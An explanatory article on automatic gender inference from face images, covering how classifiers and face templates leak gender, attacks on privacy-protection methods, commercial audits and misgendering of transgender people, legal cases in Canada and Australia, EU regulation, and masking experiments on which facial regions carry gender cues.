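# Inferring gender from face images, and what image perturbations can and cannot hide

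## What it means to infer gender from a face image

Gender inference from face images, which engineers also call automatic gender recognition, uses software to label a photograph of a face with a gender, nearly always "male" or "female". Quaresmini and Zanotti's *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes how companies build it into products for advertising, security and health care. It works whether or not the person in the photograph has agreed to it. Biometrics researchers class gender with age and ethnicity as a *soft biometric*, a trait that describes a person without identifying them. Other researchers try to conceal the trait, with methods that range from blurring the face to changing its pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Whether such a method works depends on what the software computes from the image, who is running it and how much they know.

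### From photograph to label

A typical gender classifier starts by finding the face in a photo and cropping the image around it. It then resizes and aligns the crop so that the eyes and mouth are where the next step expects them, and evens out brightness and contrast. Designers choose how much of the surroundings to keep. Karkkainen and Joo (2021) cropped faces tightly for the main experiments in *FairFace* but left a much wider margin when they tested commercial services. A wide crop keeps hair, neck and perhaps a collar, all of which the classifier can use.

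In the third step a neural network turns the crop into *features*, often a list of a few hundred numbers. Each number comes out of many layers of multiplication and addition over the pixels, and few of them correspond to anything with a name, such as a beard. (Some systems instead measure the spacing of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes.)

The last step turns the features into a score. In the simplest version, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the snapshot gives z = 1.5, then p is about 0.82. A score of 1 stands for "male" and 0 for "female", so with a threshold of 0.5 the output is "male".

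An operator who wants fewer mistakes can accept only scores very close to 0 or 1, but this leaves many images without a label. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) takes 99% confidence as the safe level for sensitive subjects. At that level, Amazon's service gave a correct gender label for 66% of the images, and Clarifai's for 60%. Some wrong labels also had very high confidence, so a strict threshold does not filter out every error.

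### How training sets the weights

The weights are learned from labeled photographs. If the snapshot is one of them and its label is "female", which counts as 0, the classifier's error is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82. The training procedure multiplies this error by the corresponding feature and a small step size, then subtracts the result from each weight. It also passes a matching correction back through the earlier layers, and repeats the process with other photographs many thousands of times. Because nobody specifies which features to use, such as beards or eyebrows, anything that correlates with the label in the training photographs gains weight, even if it isn't part of the face.

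In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained a gender classifier on crops of whole people, not just faces, from web images. They had three vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) sort three million crops into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They then assembled 100,000 images from the crops on which all three models agreed, plus some "mixed" crops on which only two did. The classifier matched the labels of held-out images 97.2% of the time, and reached 95% and 90% on two other annotated datasets. Two people checked a sample of 648 images and found that the classifier never confused male with female, but sometimes assigned a gender where they chose "unclear". In those cases the person was mostly hidden and the classifier had relied on context, particularly clothing.

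### Features from a network trained only on identity

A *face matcher*, the software that decides whether two images show the same person, starts the same way, by detecting and aligning the face and extracting features, but it is trained differently. Developers label the training photographs with names or identity numbers and adjust the network until it produces similar lists of numbers for photographs of one person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The system stores this list, called a *template* or embedding, in place of the photograph. Many recent matchers use 512 numbers, according to *IDFace* (2025). To identify a visitor, the server computes a new template, finds the closest stored one, and accepts the match if the distance between them is below a set threshold.

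Gender labels play no part in this training, yet gender can be predicted from the templates. In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained a separate small network to predict attributes using only the templates from two widely used matchers, FaceNet and ArcFace. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network predicted the gender label with a balanced accuracy of 98.9% for FaceNet and 98.4% for ArcFace. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on male-labelled and female-labelled faces, so always answering "male" scores 50% however many men the dataset contains.) On a smaller collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, the figures were 98.3% and 83.9%. Terhörst and colleagues attribute the weaker ArcFace result to a shortage of training data combined with more complex patterns in the templates. Beards, hairstyles, lipstick and heavy make-up were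 also easy to predict, which seems odd at first because a matcher should ignore features that a person can change overnight.

An attacker may not need gender labels. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, ran the same photographs through a face matcher and a general image–text model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and sentences as vectors in one shared space. They used least squares to fit a single linear map from the matcher's templates to the other model's image vectors, which takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. An attacker can then search a gallery of stored templates with a query such as "a photo of a man". Over nine queries about age, gender and ethnicity, the best-performing matcher's mapped templates scored 0.765 for ranking the right faces first, where 1 is perfect. CLIP's own image vectors scored 0.767 and unmapped templates 0.278. The map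 adds no information about individual people, so anything it reveals about them was already in their templates.

General-purpose models also contain usable face features, even without face-specific training. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 such models and found that a simple classifier applied to their features could infer gender with reasonably high accuracy.

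### What the label refers to

A gender classifier predicts how an observer would label a face, because its training labels record observers' impressions. The creators of one dataset, PubFig, showed each face to three crowdworkers and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Scheuerman and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined 92 face image databases and found 33 that label gender for each image, but only four of those explain how the labels were produced. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) also criticizes this lack of explanation, which it says conveys "a false impression of objectivity".

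Gender labels sometimes come from another classifier. The attribute labels for Labeled Faces in the Wild are an earlier classifier's scores, and Terhörst and colleagues discarded about half of them as unreliable. PubFig's unanimity rule and the model consensus used by Girrbach and colleagues also tend to remove ambiguous faces. High accuracy on the remaining faces, which were the easiest to label, therefore probably overstates how well the classifiers perform on faces in general.

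*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis package, to label each of 8,100 AI-generated images "Man" or "Woman". One of the researchers checked 50 images by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels. The images show no real people, so this agreement can only concern appearance.

Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish three things that this field often groups under "gender". Sex concerns the body, including chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs, and some people are intersex. Gender identity is how a person understands themselves, whether as a woman, a man, non-binary or otherwise. Gender expression is how someone presents to others, for instance through make-up or hair length. A photograph shows expression and some bodily traits that correlate with sex, but not identity. For most people the three line up as an observer would expect, so a guess about identity is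 often mistaken for knowledge. When they don't line up, the software misgenders people, and commercial services misgender transgender men far more often than other men.

Nearly all studies use two labels. The plainest reason is that researchers work with existing datasets, and almost all of those that Scheuerman and colleagues examined offer two categories. One dataset noted that 5% of its faces "remains unsure". The datasets follow a convention, described in Beretta's *Gender in Pixels* (2024), that gender is binary, never changes, and follows from the body. Beretta calls this view simplistic and inaccurate, and finds that it still dominates computer vision. Some researchers keep the two labels but state what they mean by them. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, 2023) uses "gender" to mean "binarized perceived gender expression", and the accuracy figures in this literature make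 sense under that definition.

### Who wants the label, and how they get it

Privacy researchers call anyone who tries to extract the gender label an *adversary*, including ordinary advertisers. Meden, Rot and colleagues (2021) note in *Privacy–Enhancing Face Biometrics* that many people are happy to post selfies under their own names but less happy about advertising based on automatic analysis of their faces. An adversary of this kind profiles strangers' photographs in bulk. Others have only face templates, such as the operator of a door-entry system who decides to learn more about visitors than entry requires, or a thief who has copied the database. An adversary can also show the photograph to a vision-language model and ask for the person's gender, which takes no training data and very little skill. *FaceXBench* (2025), a test of such models, includes the question "What is the gender of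 the person in this image?" with the options male, female, both and none of the above.

How much the adversary knows about any protection matters more than the route. A *fixed adversary* applies a classifier trained on ordinary images to altered ones without changing it, for example by downloading DeepFace and running it on blurred photographs. An *adaptive adversary* knows the protection method, or can at least run it, and designs the attack around it.

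*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) describes an adaptive attack. One target was a method that cuts a face template into blocks and shuffles them. Its designers had reported that shuffling lowered the accuracy of gender prediction on Labeled Faces in the Wild from 89.50% to 50.23%, about chance level. The attackers ran the method on photographs whose gender labels they knew, compared an intercepted template with the results, and used the labels of the closest matches to infer gender. Against this method and one other, they recovered gender with up to about 90% accuracy.

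*A False Sense of Privacy* (2023) argues that it is fair to assume such a capable adversary, by analogy with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. *SEBA* (2024) likewise assumes an attacker who knows the method and its settings but none of its secrets. Both works deal mainly with attackers who want to identify people, but the same reasoning applies to gender. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2018) puts it into practice by altering the training images, training several fresh classifiers on them, and reporting the accuracy of the best one.

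### A different attack with the same name

In machine-learning security, "attribute inference" also has an older meaning, usually inferring a private field of someone's record from the public fields and a model trained on similar records. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) show in *Inference Attacks* that the terminology is inconsistent, with some papers calling the same attack "model inversion".

*Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to faces, in an attack that is easy to confuse with inferring gender from a face image. The attacker has no photograph or template of the target and can only query a face-recognition model trained on the target's photographs. The attacker takes pictures of unrelated people and uses an image generator to make versions that differ in one attribute, such as a male or female appearance. The model then scores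 how well each version fits the target's identity. If the female-looking versions score higher, the target probably looks female too. The attack reveals information about the people in the training set, whereas inferring gender from a face image starts with the subject's own photograph or template.

### Three aims of protection

Methods that alter faces to protect privacy have different aims, and their names do not reliably show which aim a method has. Meden and colleagues found that "anonymisation" usually meant hiding identity but sometimes meant hiding traits such as gender.

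Altering a face image to hide identity can still leave gender recognizable, often on purpose. Face replacement, for example, swaps in a different face while preserving gender, expression and pose. The k-Same method replaces each group of k faces with their average, so that the chance of linking an altered image to the right original is 1/k. That guarantee does not cover gender, because the average of ten women's faces still looks like a woman.

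The opposite task is to hide gender while keeping identity. A face matcher should still match the altered selfie to its owner, and friends should still recognise the person, but a classifier should be unable to infer gender. This is hard because the numbers in a face template that encode identity also encode gender. Some of these methods hide gender only from software and leave the face looking the same to people.

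People usually hide both identity and gender with crude methods such as black patches, heavy blurring or pixelation, which remove most of what made the image useful. A tool that defeats every face matcher but leaves gender readable hides only identity, so it doesn't meet the aim of hiding gender alone or of hiding both.

### Reading the scores

Tests of gender hiding often use two measures. One is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier gives a random male-labelled face a higher score than a random female-labelled one, where higher means "more male". Suppose four male-labelled faces score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four female-labelled faces score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The male-labelled face scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

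The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the four male-labelled faces scores below 0.5 and one of the four female-labelled faces scores above it, so both error rates are 25% and the EER is 25%. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%, and a perfect classifier would bring it down to 0%.

Now suppose a protection method reverses every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.8 becomes 0.2 and so on. The AUC drops to 0.125 and the EER, at the same threshold, rises to 75%. An adversary who notices the reversal can swap the two labels and get back to 25% errors, because the scores still contain all the information. Good protection therefore keeps the error rate near 50%, and a rate far above that is a weakness. On another dataset, Adience, the block-shuffling method had a reported gender accuracy of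 44.71%. That is slightly worse protection than its 50.23% result, because someone who reversed every answer would be right 55.29% of the time.

Studies also report an equal error rate (EER) for face matching, where the errors are accepting a stranger and rejecting the right person. A method that hides gender but keeps identity should have a low matching EER and a gender EER near 50%. Shuffling raised the matching EER only from 0.49% to 0.56% on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

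Even a gender error rate of exactly 50% shows only that one particular classifier failed. Terhörst and colleagues warn that a classifier can fail because the pattern is too complex for it or because it had too few training examples, so its failure does not show that the pattern is absent.

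## Audits and uses of deployed gender classifiers

Most accuracy figures in research papers come from classifiers the researchers trained themselves. An audit instead tests a finished product from the outside. The auditor submits labelled photographs and compares the error rates for different groups of people.

### NIST and Gender Shades

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) audited nine algorithms from six developers on 951,766 visa photographs and police mugshots (Ngan and Grother, 2015, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*). The developers submitted finished software and could not adjust it to the images. The best algorithm, from NEC, labelled 96.5% of the images correctly, and the worst 88.1%. These figures exclude images for which an algorithm gave no answer, which helps MITRE's algorithm because it gave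 no answer for about 15% of images.

All nine algorithms made more mistakes on women than on men, and the gap was much wider among older people. NEC's best algorithm correctly labelled 97.3% of women among visa applicants aged 21 to 30. Among those aged 71 to 80, it correctly labelled 84.1% of women and 97.0% of men. Between the same two age groups, the accuracy of a Cognitec algorithm on women fell from 97.3% to 59.3%. With young children, the algorithms sometimes made more mistakes on boys. Neurotechnology's algorithm was right about 90.2% of girls up to the age of 10 but only 20.3% of boys, so it labelled most of these children female. High accuracy on one gender may therefore only reflect a tendency to assign that label.

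Most of the algorithms did worst on applicants from Taiwan and Japan, where they misclassified men more often than women. Ngan and Grother suggest slimmer faces, rarer beards and longer hair as possible reasons, but did not test them.

Their comparison of countries included none in Africa. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) included three in its Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Annotators assigned gender from each politician's name, title and appearance, so these labels also reflect perceived gender. A dermatologist made the final skin type assignments on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and the study counts types IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the benchmark, compared with 7.4% of Adience, an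 older test set.

Buolamwini and Gebru submitted the portraits to three commercial services, with these error rates:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three services were least accurate on darker-skinned women, but their error patterns otherwise differed. Face++, for example, was about equally accurate on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men.

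Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then the three companies had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They already knew about the benchmark, so some of this improvement may be specific to it. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

It is hard to tell from these results what caused the errors. About 97% of the darker-skinned people in the benchmark are members of African parliaments, and African and Nordic politicians may also differ in hairstyle, make-up, face shape and how their parliaments photograph them. Buolamwini and Gebru found similar gaps within the South African portraits alone, which counts against photographic quality as the main cause but leaves the other explanations open. An audit can identify whom a service misclassifies, but finding the cue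 responsible requires changing one feature while holding the others fixed. IBM researchers did this and traced the errors to facial structure more than to skin tone, although a test with synthetic faces led to a different conclusion.

### Transgender and non-binary people

When annotators assign the labels, an audit can't measure whether a service's labels match how the people in the photographs describe their own gender. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) therefore used labels that people had given themselves. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags, excluding any with hidden faces or heavy filters. They ran the photographs through the gender classifiers of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

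On average, the services' labels matched the hashtag for 98.3% of the photographs tagged #woman, 97.6% of those tagged #man, 87.3% of those tagged #transwoman and 70.5% of those tagged #transman. Amazon did worst on transgender men, labelling 134 of the 350 as female. Scheuerman and colleagues entered a score of 0% for #nonbinary, #agender and #genderqueer without running a comparison, because the services could only return "male" or "female".

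Hashtags are only a rough guide to gender, since a transgender man may well tag his photograph #man, and people who post under #transman may not be typical of transgender men. Still, the gap of 27 percentage points between the two tags is too large to dismiss. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training photographs contained few transgender people and a narrower range of appearances for "male" than for "female", but they could not check because they had no access to the training data.

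The study also looked at a separate function, which attaches descriptive words to a whole image. Microsoft's service labelled one transgender man with long wavy hair, winged eyeliner and red lipstick "woman", and Google's labelled him "lady". Yet Microsoft's service gave the label "boy" to a thin blonde transgender woman wearing fuchsia lipstick. Single cases like these are a poor guide to whether make-up or any other feature affects the labels.

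### Later tests

*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* tested Amazon's and Clarifai's services on 200 images of people with Down syndrome, a group that earlier audits had ignored, and 200 images of other people. Both services correctly labelled 85% of the males with Down syndrome, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of the other males. Requiring 99% confidence widened the gap. At that level, Amazon correctly labelled 66% of males with Down syndrome and 90% of other males, while Clarifai correctly labelled 60% and 75%. All the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or teenagers, so youth may account for part of the difference.

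Several 2026 tests of the free classifiers that researchers rely on used AI-generated faces, and their results seem to conflict. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that DeepFace classified only 11.3% of the "unhappy" women from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women, compared with 68.7% of the "happy" ones. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), DeepFace correctly classified 93% of 1,832 faces from two newer generators, and two other classifiers, FairFace and CLIP, correctly classified more than 99%.

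Both studies treat the gender in the prompt as the correct label. If a generator draws a masculine face when asked for an unhappy woman, a classifier that labels the face male is marked wrong. Newer generators probably follow the prompt more closely, which could explain much of the difference. They may also draw men and women who look more stereotypical than people on the street, in which case a classifier's score of 99% on generated faces is a poor guide to its performance on street-camera images.

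*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that two families of vision-language models have opposite gender biases on tightly cropped real photographs.

Auditors have also lacked real photographs taken with consent. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents a benchmark meant to supply them, with more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 paid volunteers from over 80 countries.

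### Cameras in shopping malls

Ngan and Grother expected companies to use gender classifiers to adapt advertising screens to the viewer, gather customer statistics and monitor areas reserved for one gender. The best-documented case of gathering customer statistics became public in 2018, when someone posted a photograph on Reddit of a directory screen in a Calgary mall displaying the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer".

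*Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Alberta and British Columbia, describes cameras that the mall owner had switched on behind the glass of its directories in 12 Canadian malls. The software found each face in view, held the image in memory for a few milliseconds, estimated age and gender, and overwrote the image. One sample record gave a 90% probability that the visitor was male.

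Cadillac Fairview said it kept only anonymous estimates of age and gender. When investigators examined the contractor's database, they found 5,061,324 face templates from an unknown number of people, each stored with the estimates, the location and the time. The contractor could not explain why the templates had been kept, because the programmer responsible had left. The templates came from FaceNet, and Terhörst and colleagues could predict gender from FaceNet templates. So even if the gender estimates had been deleted, gender could probably still have been recovered from the database.

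The commissioners accepted that an estimate of age and gender is not personal information on its own, but becomes so once a company stores it with a template, a place and a time, because the combination could identify someone. They also treated briefly capturing each image as collecting personal information, and found that the company needed express consent. The company had relied on a passage in a privacy policy of about 5,000 words, while stickers on the doors mentioned video recording only for safety and security.

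The investigators found no sign that anyone had used the templates to identify visitors. Cadillac Fairview had already stopped using the system in July 2018, and it deleted the templates it had no legal reason to keep. It disputed the findings and refused to commit to obtaining express opt-in consent if it ever resumed using the system. *Canada privacy agency raps mall owner for illegally collecting shoppers' personal data* (Warburton, 2020) reported that the case ended without a financial penalty.

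### Tickle v Giggle

Giggle was an Australian social app for women only. New users uploaded a selfie, and software from another company checked whether the face was a woman's. Making such a check stricter, so that it admits fewer men, also makes it reject more women. NIST's test results suggest that if 99% of the people a check accepted as female were women, it would reject about 10% of women.

Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman whose birth certificate records her as female, registered in early 2021 and the software let her in. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Not a giggling matter*, the company revoked her access months later, after a person reviewed her photograph. She sued, and in August 2024 a judge found indirect discrimination because the app had imposed a condition that disadvantaged transgender women, and awarded her A$10,000.

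Both sides appealed. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), decided on May 15, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia went further than the first judge. They found that Giggle and Sall Grover, who ran the app together, had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, by excluding her and then by refusing to readmit her, because of her gender-related appearance in the selfie. They raised the award to A$20,000. Giggle had argued that the app was a lawful special measure to promote equality between men and women, but the court held that this was not a defence to a claim of gender identity discrimination.

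The High Court of Australia ended the case on September 10 by refusing permission for a further appeal in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a blog post that disagrees with the outcome, points out that such a refusal sets no precedent. The May ruling still binds lower federal courts.

The classifier accepted her, as the law required, and people at the company reversed that decision. The case therefore leaves open who would be liable if the software had rejected her. This gives operators little reassurance, though, because the judges objected to exclusion based on gender-related appearance, and gender classifiers rely entirely on appearance.

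### Which companies withdrew the label

When Scheuerman and colleagues examined Google's face-analysis service, it did not classify gender, but Google's image-labelling service returned gendered labels such as "lady". In February 2020 Google told developers that the labelling service would return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". It said that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, and cited its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

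Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would remove gender from its Face service, along with age, emotion, hair, make-up and several other attributes. The change applied to new customers immediately and to existing ones a year later. The company was concerned about misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. This objection is broader than Google's because it also applies to correct labels, which can help someone discriminate.

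*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* lists IBM's service as discontinued too, so two of the three products in the Gender Shades table no longer supply the label. Amazon and Clarifai still sold it when the study tested them. Amazon's documentation says the label describes physical appearance, not gender identity, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. DeepFace, FairFace and InsightFace are free to download, so the label is still widely available, though less convenient to obtain since large vendors withdrew it.

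### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates *biometric categorisation*, which means assigning people to categories based on biometric data such as face images. Its preamble gives sex as an example of such a category. Article 5 bans systems that categorise individuals in this way to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Neither sex nor gender is on the list, so the article does not prohibit software that labels a face "female".

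It is less clear whether gender classification is "high-risk", a status that brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law, which suggests that gender classifiers are covered. However, the preamble ties this entry to the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not include sex or gender. A preamble can guide the reading of an annex but cannot override it, so a cautious vendor would assume the duties apply.

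Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Article 50 separately requires anyone who uses biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law-enforcement uses. This requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, whether or not the system is high-risk.

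The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including a guess about their gender. A company that adds an inferred gender to a customer's record needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and the customer can demand that it correct a wrong entry. Article 9 gives stricter protection to "special categories" of data, which include biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely but not gender. A company that stores a face template for identification therefore faces stricter rules than one that stores only the word "female", even if the template reveals the same thing.

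### Arguments for and against

Gender classifiers are easiest to defend when the operator only wants totals, because the operator can correct for known error rates. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of women and 95% of men correctly, and labels 475 of a shop's 1,000 visitors female. If w is the share of women, then 0.90w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.475, which gives w = 0.5, or 500 women. The shop gets the right total without knowing which visitors the software mislabeled. The correction fails if the error rates were measured on a different kind of crowd, and NIST's results for older women show how far off those rates could be.

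Researchers use such totals to check whether a collection of images represents men and women fairly. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) accounts for classifier error in its statistical tests of face datasets, and some of the results change without this correction. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a vision-language model to label 5,675,715 people detected in generated images, too many for a team to label by hand. When the researchers added "nonbinary" as an option, the model used that label only 332 times, too few for statistical analysis. The method can therefore measure the balance between people who look male and those who look female, but it is of little use for measuring how anyone else is represented.

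A correct total also doesn't help a person whom the software misgenders. Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that gender is a matter of self-identification, and that existing technical fixes neglect the relationship between the system and the person it classifies. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that a label that matches their gender might reassure some transgender people. One woman in their collection had posted a selfie on a day when she was struggling with dysphoria (distress about how one's body or social role fits one's gender), and the services described her as a "lady" and a "girl". But the same services make so many errors that they would hurt many others in her position.

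Scheuerman's team would prefer companies to drop gender classification and use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). Those labels describe things visible in the photograph. A customer could still combine them to guess gender, and the accuracy of the guess would depend on how much of the information about gender is in hair and make-up rather than in the face underneath.

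## Masking and cropping experiments: which parts of a face carry gender

To find out which parts of a face carry gender, researchers cover one part of a photograph, or everything except that part, and count how often people or software still label the gender correctly. If accuracy drops when the eyes are covered, the eyes contributed something the rest of the face could not replace, whereas high accuracy with only the eyes visible shows that they are informative on their own. The two tests can rank the parts of a face in opposite orders.

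A small drop in accuracy after masking part of a face does not mean that the part carried little information, because real faces have many overlapping cues. Suppose the brows and the eyes carry the same information, so that a classifier is right 85% of the time with either one or with both. The nose alone gives only 70%, but its information is different, so adding it raises accuracy to 88%. The nose would rank last when each part is tested alone but first in a masking test, because covering it lowers accuracy by three points, while covering the eyes has no effect if the brows are still visible.

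### What people use

Hair is such a strong cue to gender that psychologists usually remove it from face images. Burton, Bruce and Dench (1993), in *What's the difference between men and women?*, photographed adults with their hair under a swimming cap, and people judged the gender of 96% of them correctly. The researchers then measured 91 male and 88 female faces from the front and in profile, and looked for the weighted sum of measurements that best separated the two groups. Twelve distances taken from the front view gave 85% accuracy, as did six three-dimensional distances. To reach 94%, they needed 16 measurements that combined both kinds. The formula's performance only partly matched that of the viewers, who probably also used cues that distances don't capture, such as skin texture.

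Brown and Perrett (1993), in *What gives a face its gender?*, averaged 16 men's faces into one male face and 16 women's faces into one female face, and masked the ears, neck, hair and hairline. When viewers saw isolated features, the brows and eyes together were the most informative about gender, followed in order by the brows alone, the eyes alone, the whole jaw, the chin, the nose and mouth together, and the mouth alone. Only the nose, shown by itself, carried no information about gender.

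Brown and Perrett then grafted features from each averaged face into the other. This time the jaw changed the perceived gender most, followed by the brows and eyes together, the chin, and the brows alone. They attribute the difference to how the features fit together. A jaw shown alone is little more than a curve, but in a whole face it changes the proportions of everything above it. The order may not hold for other faces, since the experiment used only two, and averaging smooths away wrinkles, stubble and other individual detail.

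The result for the nose is odd, because nose measurements are among those that best separate male from female faces. Chronicle, Chan and colleagues (1995), in *You can tell by the nose*, point out that earlier tests of isolated noses used only frontal views, which may hide the relevant differences. A frontal photograph shows little of how far a nose sticks out, and laser scans show that this distance differs between the sexes on average. *Sex discrimination* (1993) reports that the average male face has a more protruding nose and brow than the average female face, as well as a more prominent chin and jaw. Altering the noses and chins of scanned heads made the heads look more masculine or more feminine.

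Wong and Estudillo (2022), in *Face masks affect emotion categorisation, age estimation, recognition, and gender classification*, asked 108 people to label the gender of 64 hairless faces, with or without a surgical mask pasted over the nose and mouth. The masks reduced accuracy only slightly, from 95.5% to 91.9%. The entire loss came from women's faces, for which accuracy fell from 92.1% to 84.9%, while accuracy for men's faces stayed at about 99%. Male participants lost about ten points on masked women's faces. Female participants lost about four, which was not statistically significant.

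Wong and Estudillo conclude that the upper half of the face provides stronger gender cues than the lower half. Their experiment shows that the upper half is usually enough to identify gender, but they did not test the lower half alone. The gap between men's and women's faces could mean that women's mouths and chins are more informative than men's, or that people tend to answer "male" when unsure.

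Some gender cues depend on more than one part of the face. In *A sex difference in facial contrast and its exaggeration by cosmetics*, Russell (2009) photographed 118 students without beards or make-up and measured how much darker their eyes and lips were than the surrounding skin. He calculated contrast by dividing the difference in brightness between the skin and these features by the sum of the two brightness values. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), women's skin averaged 157 and their eyes and lips 119, giving a contrast of (157 − 119) / (157 + 119), or about 0.14. For men, the averages were 147 and 114, giving about 0.13. The difference was statistically significant and similar in East Asian and white students. It was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, less than half the size of the difference in height between men and women.

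Russell also blended male and female faces into one that looked androgynous. It looks female when the eyes and lips are darkened and male when they are lightened, even though the skin is identical. Changing the brightness of the whole face does not have this effect. In real faces, contrast is a much weaker guide. When 29 people rated the students' faces for femininity or masculinity, the correlation with contrast was 0.24 for women and −0.05 for men after allowing for skin brightness and ethnicity, and neither was statistically significant. Make-up strengthens the cue by raising contrast, from an average of 0.12 to 0.16 in twelve women who made themselves up for a night out.

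Covering the eyes removes both their shape and their contrast with the skin, so a masking test can miss the role of contrast. The "bubbles" technique comes closer to separating the two. It samples brightness and colour separately and shows viewers random fragments of a photograph, so researchers don't have to define facial regions in advance. Medical Xpress (2015) describes an experiment in which 100 people saw such fragments for a fifth of a second and answered "man" or "woman". Brightness was useful around the eyes and eyebrows, and colour was useful around the mouth.

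### Single regions and software

Bhattacharyya, Saini and colleagues (2017), in *Recognizing Gender from Human Facial Regions using Genetic Algorithm*, tested how well software does with one region at a time. They used 1,757 frontal photographs from Adience, leaving out children whose gender was unclear to the eye. Their program located 49 landmarks on each face, used them to cut out ten overlapping regions, and described each region by its pattern of edges. They trained a separate classifier for each region and tested it on photographs it had not seen:

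| Region | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left eye | 84.1% |
| Both eyes | 83.3% |
| Right eye | 82.9% |
| Left half of the face | 82.7% |
| Right half of the face | 80.3% |
| Lower nose | 79.6% |
| Lips | 78.3% |
| Whole nose | 77.2% |
| Upper nose | 75.8% |
| Forehead | 74.0% |

Always answering "female" would have been right 52% of the time, so even the forehead is informative. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then combined the ten scores in a weighted sum. They chose the weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and slightly alters the best sets of weights found so far. The weighted sum was 87.7% accurate, less than four percentage points better than the left eye alone, so the regions must contain largely the same information.

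The order of the table is only approximate. A picture of both eyes scored slightly lower than a picture of the left eye, even though it contains at least as much information. With this many photographs, chance alone can produce a gap of about a point. The ranking also depends on how the software describes a region. This program first converted every photograph to greyscale, which removed the colour of the lips, and the bubbles experiment suggests that people use colour around the mouth.

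Özbudak, Kirci and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the facial and racial features on gender classification*, did the reverse, masking the forehead, eyebrows, eyes, nose, lips and chin in turn. They found that the nose had the most influence on the result. The nose ranked near the bottom in the Adience test, but both results can be right if the nose supplies information that other regions lack, as in the example of the brows and eyes.

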